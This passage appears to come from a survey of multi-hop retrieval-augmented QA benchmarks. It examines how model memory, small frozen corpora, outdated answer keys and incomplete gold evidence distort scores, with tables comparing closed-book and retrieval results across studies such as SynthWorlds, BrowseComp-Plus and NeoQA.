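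A model can have an answer in memory even if it never saw the question. Developers can search their training text for a benchmark's questions and delete them, but they will not delete everything Wikipedia has on a subject such as Namibia. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of models that run their own web searches, makes the same distinction and notes that checks for leaked questions miss answers drawn from broad knowledge of the world. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, adds that MuSiQue's unanswerable questions guard against shortcuts, but that the set never changes and so remains open to contamination.

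### The closed-book score

The basic control is to ask a model the questions without giving it the documents. Its accuracy is called the closed-book score. Several papers on retrieval systems report this score for the three Wikipedia benchmarks, usually in an appendix. Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, tested GPT-4o mini and, on MuSiQue only, GPT-5. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) gives accuracy for the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, cite an F1 of just over 26 on MuSiQue for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

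The first row of the table is the 2021 model that Trivedi and colleagues trained on each benchmark's questions without the passages.

| Model | Measure | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 2021 | F1 | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | F1 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | F1 | – | – | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | F1 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 | F1 | – | – | 37.6 |
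| GLM-5.1 | accuracy | 70 | 53 | 30 |
| Qwen3-Max | accuracy | 74 | 52 | 25 |

MuSiQue filtered out questions whose first step its 2021 models could answer without the text. GPT-5 now scores eight times as high without the text as the paper's trained model did. The strongest models of late 2026 are not in the table, and they probably remember more.

A closed-book score is easiest to interpret next to the score with documents. Qwen3-Max could already answer most HotpotQA questions from memory, and it answered 92% correctly with access to external knowledge. On MuSiQue, its accuracy rose from 25% without that access to 90% with it. Jenkins and colleagues' own system reached best F1 scores of 77.2 on HotpotQA, 82.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 65.1 on MuSiQue. With no documents, Gemini 3 Flash reached 69%, 59% and 45% of those scores. Jenkins and colleagues describe HotpotQA as nearly solved and as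 the least informative dataset in their retrieval experiments.

Some correct closed-book answers are guesses. About half of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA end in a comparison, usually between two options. If the questions in these tests have a similar mix, a model that guessed on every comparison and got everything else wrong would score around 25%, close to GPT-4o mini's exact-match score of 23.1.

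The wording of the prompt matters even more. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a closed-book score of 0.00 on a version of HotpotQA when the model got the full system's prompt with the retrieved text removed. When the prompt asked for a best guess, the score rose to 0.67, most of what the full system achieved with retrieval. The model could produce many of the answers from memory but did not give them without evidence until it was asked to guess. A closed-book score of zero therefore doesn't show that the answers were absent from memory unless the prompt pushes the model to answer.

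This also affects benchmarks that use closed-book tests as a filter. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory for AI agents, put 1,604 questions to three models without the documents and flagged a question if at least two models answered correctly. The prompt told the models to abstain unless they were confident, so questions that a model could have guessed correctly may have passed. The paper also warns against treating the three models' closed-book score on the remaining 1,414 questions as an independent baseline. Their score is low because the filter kept the questions that they mostly failed, and a model not used in the filtering could score much higher.

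### Date windows expire

A benchmark can also rule out memory by using text published after the models' training cutoffs. Tang and Yang did this for MultiHop-RAG with articles from late 2023, but all the leading models now have later cutoffs, so their training text may include any of those articles.

That makes it possible, but not certain, that a model remembers the answer. A report on one Chicago Bears game appears in far fewer places than the name of Namibia's first president, so a model is less likely to retain it. Llama-3-8B, whose training cutoff falls before the first article, scored 49.0% without documents, which gives a rough baseline. If a newer model did much better without documents, the score alone would not show whether it remembered the articles or had better general knowledge.

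A date window therefore protects a benchmark only against models with cutoffs before its first article. A model released in 2026 may have seen the MultiHop-RAG articles in training, so its score is weaker evidence than Llama-3-8B's that the answers came from the supplied documents. Selecting questions that current models get wrong also becomes less reliable as newer models learn the answers. Gu and colleagues cite ToolQA, a 2023 benchmark that included math problems ChatGPT had got wrong, and later work suggesting that newer models may have memorized many of the answers.

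Questions about recent events can also become answerable from memory sooner than a model's cutoff date suggests. *LiveBrowseComp* points out that major news can enter a model within days, through further training after the main run. Its questions depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was made, and every model tested scored below 2% without tools. These questions will also become answerable from memory as new models come out, so the makers will need to keep replacing them.

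### SynthWorlds: one set of facts under two sets of names

A closed-book score shows how often a model can answer correctly without the documents, but not how much its memory helps when it has them. To measure that, Gu and colleagues built two collections of documents that differ only in their names and dates, one about real people and places and the other about invented ones.

They started with Wikidata, the database behind 2WikiMultihopQA, and collected a connected set of facts by following links outward from popular topics. A language model then invented a new name for every person, place and organization. Each name had to suit the type of thing it named, so that a river still sounded like a river, and related names had to change together. For example, Vancouver became Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. They moved all dates by 39 years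 and left out other numbers, such as heights, because a mountain of 8,848 meters is recognizably Everest under any name.

GPT-5 mini then wrote a document about each entity, using the invented names first to keep it from adding facts it already knew, such as something about Vienna in a document about Austria. The model tagged each name in the text, and a second pass replaced the tagged names with the real ones, so the two versions of a document have nearly identical sentences. Finally, the team told a model that each invented page described something real in disguise, asked it to identify the subject, and deleted every page it recognized.

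Each collection has 6,290 documents and about 161,000 facts. The paper's list of contributions gives 6,920, which looks like two swapped digits. The reported link density of 0.23% matches 6,290 documents, since the average page has 14.6 links and 14.6 / 6,289 is 0.23%. With 6,920 documents, the density would be 0.21%.

The 1,200 pairs of questions use the same six shapes as MuSiQue. Software selects facts that form one of these shapes, each from a different page. A model writes a one-hop question for each fact, then combines the questions into one that does not name the bridge entities. Swapping the names produces the other question in each pair. For example, "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" becomes the same question about Derek Veylan, and the answer changes from George Vancouver to Altheon Metronis.

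One researcher checked 30 pairs and found no faults, but with so small a sample, up to a tenth of all pairs could still be faulty. In one of the paper's own examples, the real-name version asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the conversion missed. A model could not answer that question from memory, so errors like this would make the measured advantage of real names slightly too small.

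Let P_R be a model's score with real names and P_S its score with invented ones. The knowledge advantage gap is

KA = P_R − P_S

Since the facts, documents and reasoning steps match, the difference should come from what the model already knows about the real names. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5 mini and then the gap for three other models.

| What the model gets | Real names | Invented names | KA | KA, Gemini 2.0 Flash | KA, gpt-oss-20b | KA, gpt-oss-120b |
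|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| One round of retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Retrieval alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| All the gold documents and some distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −10.3 | −9.2 |

Without documents, the models scored about 20 on the real questions and almost zero on the invented ones, so the renaming prevented them from answering from memory. One round of retrieval raised both scores but widened the gap between them by 1 to 5 points. For any one model, this increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but it occurred in all four models.

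The gap between scores on real and invented questions narrowed when the models could alternate between searching and reasoning. It narrowed for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash because their scores on the invented questions rose sharply. The two gpt-oss models had trouble with the prompt format, and their scores on the real questions fell, so their narrower gap does not show that they searched better.

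When the models were given all the gold documents, the gap disappeared, and all four did slightly better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that memorized facts about real names can distract a model from the text. Memory seems to help mainly by making up for missing evidence, which fits MuSiQue's low BNR in the deletion tests.

The retriever also did worse with invented names. In one round, it put 56% of the gold documents in its top five for the real questions and 45% for the invented ones, even though the two collections have the same structure. It uses a language model to index the documents, and Gu and colleagues suspect that such retrievers work poorly on unfamiliar material. The drop may also be partly because embedding models represent made-up words less precisely than familiar ones. That has little to do with knowing facts, but KA includes both effects.

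### Why subtracting the closed-book score is not enough

A natural correction for memory is to subtract the closed-book score from the score with documents and credit the system with the difference. SynthWorlds can test this correction because its invented-name score directly measures how the same system performs without useful memory.

Plain subtraction ignores overlap. Suppose a model answers a share c of the questions from memory and would answer a share d from documents alone. If the two are independent, its score with both is

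S = c + (1 − c)d

Subtracting c leaves (1 − c)d, which is less than d, because some of the remembered answers were also in the documents. Solving for d gives (S − c) / (1 − c). Here are both corrections for GPT-5 mini, treating F1 as a rough success rate:

| | Real names | Minus closed-book score | Corrected for overlap | Actual score, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of retrieval | 49.8 | 28.2 | 36.0 | 24.4 |
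| Retrieval alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 32.7 | 41.7 | 38.1 |
| All the gold documents | 88.1 | 66.5 | 84.8 | 90.1 |

Subtraction removes too much when the model has all the evidence and too little when it has only one round of retrieval. The second correction works fairly well with the gold documents but leaves the score about 12 points too high for one round of retrieval. Both corrections assume that memory helps only by supplying whole answers, but it also helps the model find evidence.

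A model can know some of the facts a question needs without knowing all of them. If it knows each fact with probability m, independently of the others, it answers a k-hop question from memory with probability m^k. Jenkins and colleagues' MuSiQue sample is 52% two-hop, 32% three-hop and 17% four-hop questions, and on that mix Qwen3-Max's 25% accuracy from memory corresponds to an m of about 0.58. Such a model would know some but not all of the needed facts for about 63% of the questions. It would fail these without documents, but would have less to look for when it can search. The true share of such questions is probably lower, since a model that knows one fact about a subject tends to know others.

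Kim and colleagues found that when GPT-5 rewrote search queries, it often supplied bridge entities it had never retrieved. On the Namibia question, a model that does this could search directly for Sam Nujoma's successor, without needing the passage that names Nujoma as the first president.

Memory also guides the choice between candidates. In a second SynthWorlds task, a model must click links to get from one page to another. GPT-5 mini could read the full text of each page it visited and reached the target in 52% of cases with real names and 31% with invented ones. The links were the same in both versions, so it must have chosen better among the real names. In 35% of its steps in the real-name version, its written reasoning included something that had not appeared on any page so far.

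*LiveBrowseComp* reports similar behavior on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. For every model, more than half of the search queries drew on ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in the search results. The study then removed all the documents that supported the answers and left the search tool running. On average, models solved 6.2% of the questions at least once in four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools, because fruitless searching led them away from answers they already had.

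A system with documents can score lower than the same model does closed-book. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 49.0 with no documents and 42.0 with one round of retrieval. Subtracting the closed-book score would put the contribution of the documents at −7 points, although Jenkins and colleagues' multi-step system reached 82.5 with the same model.

They use a different correction in their measure of cost per correct answer. They ask the model each question ten times without documents and weight a correct answer by −log₂ r, where r is the share of the ten attempts that succeeded. A question the model always gets right has a weight of 0, one it gets right half the time has a weight of 1, and one it gets right once in ten has a weight of about 3.3. This avoids subtraction, but a question can still get a high weight when only the last fact it requires is missing from the model's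 memory.

Kim and colleagues defend ordinary comparisons because all the methods they tested used the same model, GPT-4o mini, so memory should help each of them about equally. They chose a weaker model because it remembers less. They also tested a stricter version of their system that had to ground each answer in specific documents. On 634 MuSiQue questions, its F1 was almost the same as the original's (61.7 against 61.9). That is good evidence that the documents support the answers, but a model can find support for an answer it already remembers.

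The SynthWorlds results count against the assumption that memory helps every retrieval method equally. Switching GPT-5 mini from one round of retrieval to the alternating method raised its F1 by 4.5 points with real names and by 13.7 with invented ones. Real names hid most of the improvement because the model's memory had already been making up for the weaker single-round retrieval.

### When using memory is fair

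In ordinary use, people usually want a system to rely on what it already knows, which also saves searches. *LiveBrowseComp* criticizes remembered answers but still says that a good search agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing. If the claim is only that a system answers questions about well-known public facts, the system's score supports that claim no matter how many answers came from memory.

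A higher total score does not necessarily mean that a model searches better. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools and 73.0% with them, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. MiniMax had less room to improve, but DeepSeek's gain was also larger as a share of the questions each model could not answer without tools, at 62% against 51%.

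A model's memory can also cause wrong answers when it conflicts with the documents. Jenkins and colleagues reviewed 50 of their system's wrong answers on MuSiQue and attributed 23 to poor judgment by a model that had sufficient evidence. One recurring cause was that the model relied on its memory over the retrieved text. That mistake would be serious when answering questions about a company's files, where a contract or a price may have changed since the model was trained.

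Companies often run these benchmarks to predict how well a system will work on their private documents, and memorized answers undermine that use most. The invented names in SynthWorlds are a fair stand-in for a company's own customers and projects, since the model has seen neither. With one round of retrieval, GPT-5 mini's F1 was 49.8 on familiar names and 24.4 on unfamiliar ones, so a buyer who relied on the first score would have expected about twice the performance shown by the second.

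## What a small, frozen corpus leaves out

Even when a model gets all its correct answers from the documents rather than from memory, its score depends on which documents it had to search. Most benchmarks use a fixed corpus, collected once and never updated, which is often hundreds of times smaller than Wikipedia. A system can do well on such a corpus and much worse on a larger, newer or messier one.

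### How corpus size changes the score

To test search without indexing all of Wikipedia, researchers often take about 1,000 questions or fewer, pool the paragraphs supplied with them and remove duplicates. For 1,000 MuSiQue questions, that gives at most 20,000 paragraphs. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the paragraphs of the first 500 questions from each benchmark they used, so their systems searched at most 10,000 paragraphs for MuSiQue and 5,000 for each of the others. The researchers state that this is not the same as searching all of Wikipedia.

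Bänziger and colleagues pooled the entire validation sets, which gave about 26,300 documents for MuSiQue and 56,700 for 2WikiMultihopQA. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) paired MuSiQue questions with an April 2025 copy of the whole English Wikipedia, which has 6,954,909 articles.

The clearest comparison between settings is still on HotpotQA, where Yang and colleagues' system lost about half its score on bridge questions when it had to search Wikipedia. Results on MuSiQue suggest a similar pattern. The supplied paragraphs always include all the gold evidence. Bänziger and colleagues' plain embedding search of the pooled corpus put 61% of the gold evidence in its top ten results. Li, Fu and colleagues' embedding search of all of Wikipedia put about 36% there, excluding their one-hop questions.

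Corpus size does not explain the whole gap, because the two teams used different embedding models and different questions, and Li, Fu and colleagues retrieved whole articles instead of paragraphs. But Bänziger and colleagues' questions name both ends of the chain, including the answer, which should have made their search easier.

A gold passage is harder to retrieve from a larger corpus. To reach the top ten, it must outscore 99.97% of documents in the pooled corpus of 26,300 and 99.9999% in a Wikipedia corpus of 6.95 million. A passage that outscores 99.9% of other text would rank about 27th in the pool and about 7,000th in Wikipedia. This would hold if the pool were a random sample of Wikipedia. The real difference is smaller, because MuSiQue chose the pool's paragraphs to look like evidence, which makes them harder to outscore than random text.

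Retrieval misses the largest share of gold articles when the chain is long, because the question does not name the later documents. The table gives the percentage of gold articles that the embedding search over all of Wikipedia found.

| Hops | In the top 10 articles | In the top 160 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 94 |
| 2 | 42 | 58 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 13 | 30 |

The last row covers only 32 questions. The one-hop questions come from a different benchmark, Natural Questions, so part of the drop after the first row may be due to differences between the benchmarks.

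Pooling also discards the hyperlinks between articles. Li, Fu and colleagues used these links to rank pages higher if they were connected to the best search results, which raised the 58% for two-hop questions to 79%. Researchers can't reproduce this gain with a pool of loose paragraphs unless they rebuild the connections, as Bänziger and colleagues did using names that documents share.

A small corpus also hides how many tokens some methods need for indexing. The graph method LightRAG used 263 million tokens to index the 26,300 MuSiQue documents, or about 10,000 per document. At that rate, indexing all of English Wikipedia would take about 70 billion tokens, and probably more, since full articles are longer than MuSiQue's paragraphs. HippoRAG 2, another graph method, needed about a ninth as many tokens as LightRAG.

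### Reading the corpus instead of searching it

MultiHop-RAG's corpus is so small that a model may not need to search it at all. Its 609 news articles average about 2,046 tokens, so the whole corpus comes to

609 × 2,046 ≈ 1.25 million tokens

The whole MultiHop-RAG corpus would fit in a two-million-token prompt, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted in 2024, and 80% of it would fit in the one-million-token prompts that several later models accept. For a query that names two news sources, the articles from those sources total only about 49,000 tokens on average, which any leading model can process at once. A high score on MultiHop-RAG is therefore weak evidence that a system can search a large collection.

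Putting the whole corpus into the prompt for each of the 2,556 queries would take about 3.2 billion tokens. Extra text can also lower accuracy. Li, Fu and colleagues gave 12 models the gold articles alone, then added the highest-ranked other articles until the prompt reached 128,000 tokens. Every model scored lower with the longer prompt, even though it still contained the gold articles. When the added articles came from the embedding search, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from an F1 of 76 to 67, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B from 68 to 26. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can handle much longer prompts. Claude Opus 5 did well in the long-document tests by Tao and colleagues, where some prompts were nearly half the length of the MultiHop-RAG corpus.

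### Answers that go out of date

Some answers change while the answer key stays the same. For example, the answer to MuSiQue's question about the number of Germans in Brazil depends on the year of the count. This does little harm while the corpus and the key come from the same period, because the documents still support the old answer. It causes problems when researchers combine an old key with newer text, or when a model's training data contains a more recent answer than the key.

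Li, Fu and colleagues paired questions from 2021 and earlier with Wikipedia as it stood in 2025, so some of the original answers could be out of date. They checked the questions by hand for outdated answers and ambiguity and kept 500, 400 of them from MuSiQue. They do not report how many they removed.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran into outdated answers in *LoRU*, a study of how to detect wrong answers, in which models answered MuSiQue questions without documents. They sampled 500 four-hop questions and dropped 42 (8.4%). Some had answers that change over time, and others had several valid interpretations. In other cases, the model's answer differed from the key only in its level of detail, such as a city instead of one of its districts, or a trial run gave no final answer. They report only the total, so the share of outdated answers in their sample is below 8.4%, not counting any they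 missed.

The corpus can also be older than the questions. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. But Ho and colleagues published 2WikiMultihopQA in 2020, and one of their example questions is about *Tenet*, a film released that year. The 2018 copy has no article on the film, so no system could find its director there.

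### Links that no document supports

Even when the text and the answer key are from the same period, the gold evidence may not support every step. Bänziger and colleagues checked this by matching words in 2,066 MuSiQue chains and 6,785 chains from 2WikiMultihopQA. Each bridge entity had to appear in both documents it connects, and the two ends of the chain had to appear in the gold evidence. At least one link failed in 312 of the MuSiQue chains (15%) and in 95 of the 2WikiMultihopQA chains (1.4%).

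The 15% probably overstates the errors in MuSiQue. In 163 questions, the missing name was the chain's starting point, which MuSiQue does not always record. When it doesn't, a language model picked the starting point out of the question, and a manual check of 100 of its choices found 8 wrong. The bridge entities come from MuSiQue's data, and 186 questions (9%) failed on one of those. Some of these failures may be harmless, since the check does not count "American" as a match for "United States". 2WikiMultihopQA's own check for names in the text helps to explain its low failure rate.

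Word matching also misses errors like the one in 2WikiMultihopQA's Rakel Dink question, where the paragraph includes both names but does not mention the marriage.

When Bänziger and colleagues scored their system only on the MuSiQue questions that passed, the share of bridge entities it named rose from 71.7% to 74.8%, and the share of links it recovered rose from 28.4% to 32.4%. Unsupported links affect every system, so they probably distort individual scores more than comparisons between systems. Even so, a change of three or four points is as large as some gains that researchers report for new methods. Ming and colleagues, for example, beat the best competing system on HotpotQA by two F1 points.

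### Evidence that nobody marked

The opposite problem is that some text supports the answer but the benchmark's makers did not mark it as gold. Retrieval scores give no credit for finding it. For example, *QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) counts only the documents on the benchmark's list, both in recall and in full recall, which is 1 only if the search found all of them.

Suppose a search for the Namibia question returns the passage that identifies Sam Nujoma as the first president and a biography that names his successor, but not the marked passage about the succession. The reader has enough evidence to answer the question, but recall is still 1/2 and full recall is 0.

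Unmarked articles that state the answer should be more common in a larger corpus, since Wikipedia repeats many facts across articles. Incomplete marking may therefore explain part of the fall in recall between a pooled corpus and all of Wikipedia. The same problem applies to the long prompts that Li, Fu and colleagues built, because they treated every unmarked article as a distractor, even if it stated the answer. Such an article would help a model, so distractors that didn't state the answer might have lowered the scores further.

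Bänziger and colleagues estimated how often their own scoring rejected a valid chain. Their system had to explain how two entities are related, and on 1,000 questions made from MuSiQue, 80 of its chains differed substantially from the gold chain. In a blind check against the documents the system had retrieved, 70 of these were judged valid, though all had scored zero. One question was what links Australia to Lyons's death in 1939. The gold chain goes through Robert Menzies, who became prime minister after Joseph Lyons died. The system's chain went through Lyons himself, which is more direct.

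The four competing systems had between 20 and 58 such chains each, so counting them would not have changed the ranking. The 7% rate is probably higher than the rate for ordinary MuSiQue questions, because two entities can be related in many ways, while most ordinary questions ask for one particular fact.

### Subjects and kinds of text

The main benchmarks are in English and favor well-documented subjects. HotpotQA draws many of its questions from popular Wikipedia pages, and MultiHop-RAG's three months of news are mostly about sports and technology.

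A short period of news also makes it easier to find evidence from the right date than it would be in a real archive. One MultiHop-RAG query depends on whether Nike's net income fell. Three months of news can cover only one or two of Nike's quarterly reports, so a system that finds a figure has probably found the right one. A ten-year archive would cover about 40, so the system would have to choose the correct quarter.

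Wikipedia and news articles are also edited prose, written for readers new to the subject. A company's files may include drafts, scanned tables, emails full of private abbreviations, and several versions of the same contract. Some newer tests use other kinds of text. Huang and colleagues include ConcurrentQA, which combines Wikipedia with company emails, and Ming and colleagues include AuthTrace, whose collections each come from a single author.

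The kind of text may affect which system looks best. In the tests by Ming and colleagues, LightRAG was the strongest competitor on all three Wikipedia benchmarks, but HippoRAG 2 was the strongest on AuthTrace. AuthTrace was also graded differently, so the text may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

### BrowseComp-Plus and the case for freezing a corpus

The great advantage of a fixed corpus is that anyone can repeat the test. Live search engines change their rankings, and pages change or disappear. If two teams test their systems on the open web a few months apart, neither can tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from changes in the web.

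BrowseComp-Plus (2025) responds to this problem by pairing 830 hard BrowseComp-style questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, which contains both the evidence and distractors. It also comes with a ready-made search index.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used it to compare two ways of searching. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly with an embedding-based search tool and 80.0% when it used command-line tools to search the raw text for exact words. The cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The model, questions and documents were the same, so the difference comes from the search method and the software that ran the agent. On the live web, a change in the search engine between the two tests could have caused part of the difference.

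A fixed corpus also lets its makers mark the gold documents in advance, so researchers can check what a search found. For 176 questions, only the command-line agent gave the correct answer. The embedding search had found all the gold documents for 59 of them, some for 83 and none for 34, so most of these failures occurred after it had found at least part of the evidence.

The results also depend on the size of the corpus. Li, Zhang and colleagues added general web pages to BrowseComp-Plus's 100,000 documents to bring the collection to 200,000. On a sample of 100 questions, the command-line agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 documents its accuracy was 37.5%, and it ran out of tool calls on 20 questions. An index can handle extra documents with much less extra work, so the command-line agent's 11-point lead might shrink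 or reverse on a larger collection. The benchmark therefore can't show which method is better on the whole web.

The effect of size also depends on the questions. The same command-line agent scored 88% on HotpotQA, 82% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 74% on MuSiQue with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is far larger than 400,000 documents. Those questions usually name a person, place or work that an exact search can find immediately, whereas BrowseComp's questions tend to give only vague clues. The model may also have memorized some of the answers. All the scores in that test are even percentages, which suggests about 50 questions per benchmark. With so few questions, differences of a few points mean little.

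The evidence marked in a fixed corpus may be incomplete. In another test on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, a command-line agent using the smaller GPT-5.4 nano answered 73 correctly but came across a gold document on only 70, so it must have answered at least three without seeing any of the marked evidence. It could have remembered or guessed those answers, or found them in unmarked documents.

An agent can also look up a benchmark's answers if they are public. To prevent this, Li, Zhang and colleagues turned off their Claude agent's web tools and blocked its access to the folder with the benchmark data. But turning off the web removes part of what a web agent normally does, such as finding a page published that morning.

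## Replacing the corpus with recent or invented documents

A fixed corpus lets researchers repeat a test, but its contents eventually reach the training text of new models. To deal with this, some researchers build questions from documents published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and some invent documents about people and events that do not exist. Others change the facts in an old benchmark, so that a remembered answer becomes wrong.

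### How quickly models learn the answers

In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three of Alibaba's Qwen models film and sports questions from March 2024, without giving them any documents, to show how fast a question set ages. The table gives each model's knowledge cutoff and its accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Qwen2-72B (June 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (October 2023) | Qwen3-32B (mid-2024) |
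|---|---|---|---|
| Film, all | 24.4 | 34.3 | 43.9 |
| Film, fast-changing facts | 5.4 | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| Sports, all | 16.2 | 23.8 | 32.7 |
| Sports, fast-changing facts | 3.8 | 11.6 | 27.4 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the later cutoffs. They note that accuracy on the sports questions doubled from the oldest model to the newest, while the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, rose by only 6.7%. But a percentage rise in these ratings means little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The 84-point gap between Qwen2 and Qwen3 implies that people would prefer Qwen3's answer about 62% of the time, a clear improvement.

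The models also differ in size and training, so the cutoff cannot explain all of the differences in their scores. Qwen2.5's cutoff is only four months later than Qwen2's, yet it scored ten points higher on film questions, few of which can depend on those four months. The best evidence that the cutoff matters comes from sports questions, where Qwen3 led Qwen2.5 by 16 points on fast-changing facts and by 9 points overall. On film questions, Qwen3's lead was smaller for fast-changing facts than overall.

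In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024. It did better on the older quizzes, and its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023. A stated cutoff is therefore only a rough guide to what a model knows about the months before it.

### HybridRAG-Bench: questions from new research papers

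HybridRAG-Bench, by Lin and colleagues, is software for making a new benchmark whenever the old one has aged. It works in four stages:

1. The software downloads papers on a chosen subject from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for a period after the models' cutoffs.
2. A language model extracts entities, such as methods and datasets, and the relations between them. It merges different names for the same thing. The result is a knowledge graph in which each relation keeps a link to its supporting text.
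3. The software picks a path through the graph, and the last entity on the path becomes the answer. A language model then writes a question from the path and its supporting text, without naming the entities in between.
4. A language model removes questions that the evidence cannot answer and those with phrases such as "in this paper".

Lin and colleagues made 2,869 questions about reinforcement learning, governance and bioinformatics. About 42% of them depend on a single relation, sometimes with a condition such as a date. Another 34% are multi-hop, and nearly half of those pass through entities with many connections, so a system has more wrong links it could follow. The rest are counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if some detail were different, and open-ended questions that call for a short explanation. Three people reviewed 100 questions on each subject and judged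 92% of the answers correct.

The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2, the largest of the seven models tested, as graded by a language model. The last two rows leave out the counterfactual questions and are calculated from the published scores for each question type.

| | Reinforcement learning | Governance | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 37.8 | 43.6 | 39.9 |
| One round of text retrieval | 43.7 | 41.8 | 48.6 |
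| GraphRAG | 70.9 | 61.0 | 68.3 |
| EvoReasoner | 75.7 | 69.2 | 75.9 |
| No documents, no counterfactuals | 32 | 34 | 38 |
| One round of retrieval, no counterfactuals | 48 | 48 | 51 |

One round of retrieval adds 13 to 16 points on every subject if the counterfactual questions are left out. When they are included, it seems to help little, and on governance it seems to do harm. This is because DeepSeek got about 80% of the counterfactual questions right with no documents but only 12% to 16% with one round of retrieval. Lin and colleagues found that models often answered "I don't know" to these questions when given a few facts from the graph, and the retrieved passages probably had the same effect.

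DeepSeek still answered about a third of the remaining questions without documents, including roughly a quarter of the multi-hop ones. The most likely reason is that papers new enough to pass a date filter also contain old facts. For example, a recent paper on reinforcement learning will usually describe methods that researchers have used for years, and a model can answer questions about those methods from memory.

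The comparison between systems may also be biased. EvoReasoner, the best system in the table, and the program that built the graph both come from earlier work by Lin and others. EvoReasoner can search the same graph that the questions were made from, whereas GraphRAG builds its own from the text. This could explain some of the five to eight points between them.

A language model must read every paper for each new edition, so the cost rises in proportion to the amount of text. A new edition is needed each time the tested models' training cutoffs pass the papers' publication dates.

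### NeoQA: fictional news

Invented documents should not go out of date, because future training text will not report the events in them unless the benchmark itself leaks. Glockner and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 15 fictional timelines of ten news events each. For each event, GPT-4o wrote an outline of 20 to 30 one-sentence facts and updated a list of the people and organizations involved. The model was given all the earlier outlines and the current list each time to keep the story consistent.

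A model could still retell a real scandal with the names changed. Glockner and colleagues therefore checked the names against Wikipedia and had GPT-4o propose several continuations of each story that could not all be true. The software picked one at random, so the story diverged from any real events it started from. GPT-4o then wrote 1,800 news articles, each covering some of the facts of one event in one of four styles, such as "sensational".

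In one timeline, blogger Selvia Renek publishes an investigation that spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. She later writes an article questioning whether a new certification program is robust enough. A multi-hop question asks what the author of the #SourcingScandal piece questioned about the program, so Renek is the bridge entity. An altered version asks what she questioned about the program's cost, and the correct response is that the articles do not support an answer.

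Glockner and colleagues checked each question by having GPT-4o answer it from only the facts used to build it, and removed the 1,122 questions (42.5%) on which the model failed. This check shows that the facts are sufficient to answer the remaining questions, but not that each fact is necessary. On a sample of 350 items, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the benchmark's answer 94% of the time, though the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

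The models in the main test received up to 120 articles and chose from seven options, including that the question could not be answered. Qwen2.5-32B, the best of them overall, got 79% of the multi-hop questions right when it had all the evidence. When a necessary article was missing, it chose the "cannot be answered" option only 42% of the time. On a smaller sample, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% with all the evidence and 25% with a necessary article missing.

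The models had the most trouble when the missing fact was the one identifying the bridge entity. In 70% to 91% of their errors in these cases, depending on the model, they gave the original answer as if nothing were missing. The models could not have remembered Selvia Renek, so they must have skipped the step of identifying the bridge entity.

The invented text was still partly predictable. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of four-option questions without the articles. It scored 24.4% on questions about the time between two events, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 53.6% on multi-hop questions, equivalent to answering 38% of them reliably and guessing the rest. The team found no obvious clues and suspects that text written by one language model is easier for a similar model to predict. The options could also be responsible, if the true answer tends to be the most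 natural of the four. Questions without options, like those in SynthWorlds, would be much harder to guess.

### PhantomWiki and RIKER: worlds made by rules

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) builds its corpus without language models. It generates family trees one relative at a time, assigns friendships at random, and gives everyone a job, a hobby and a date of birth that fits the family tree. Templates then turn these facts into short articles with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." In early trials, Llama-3.3-70B made factual errors when it wrote the articles.

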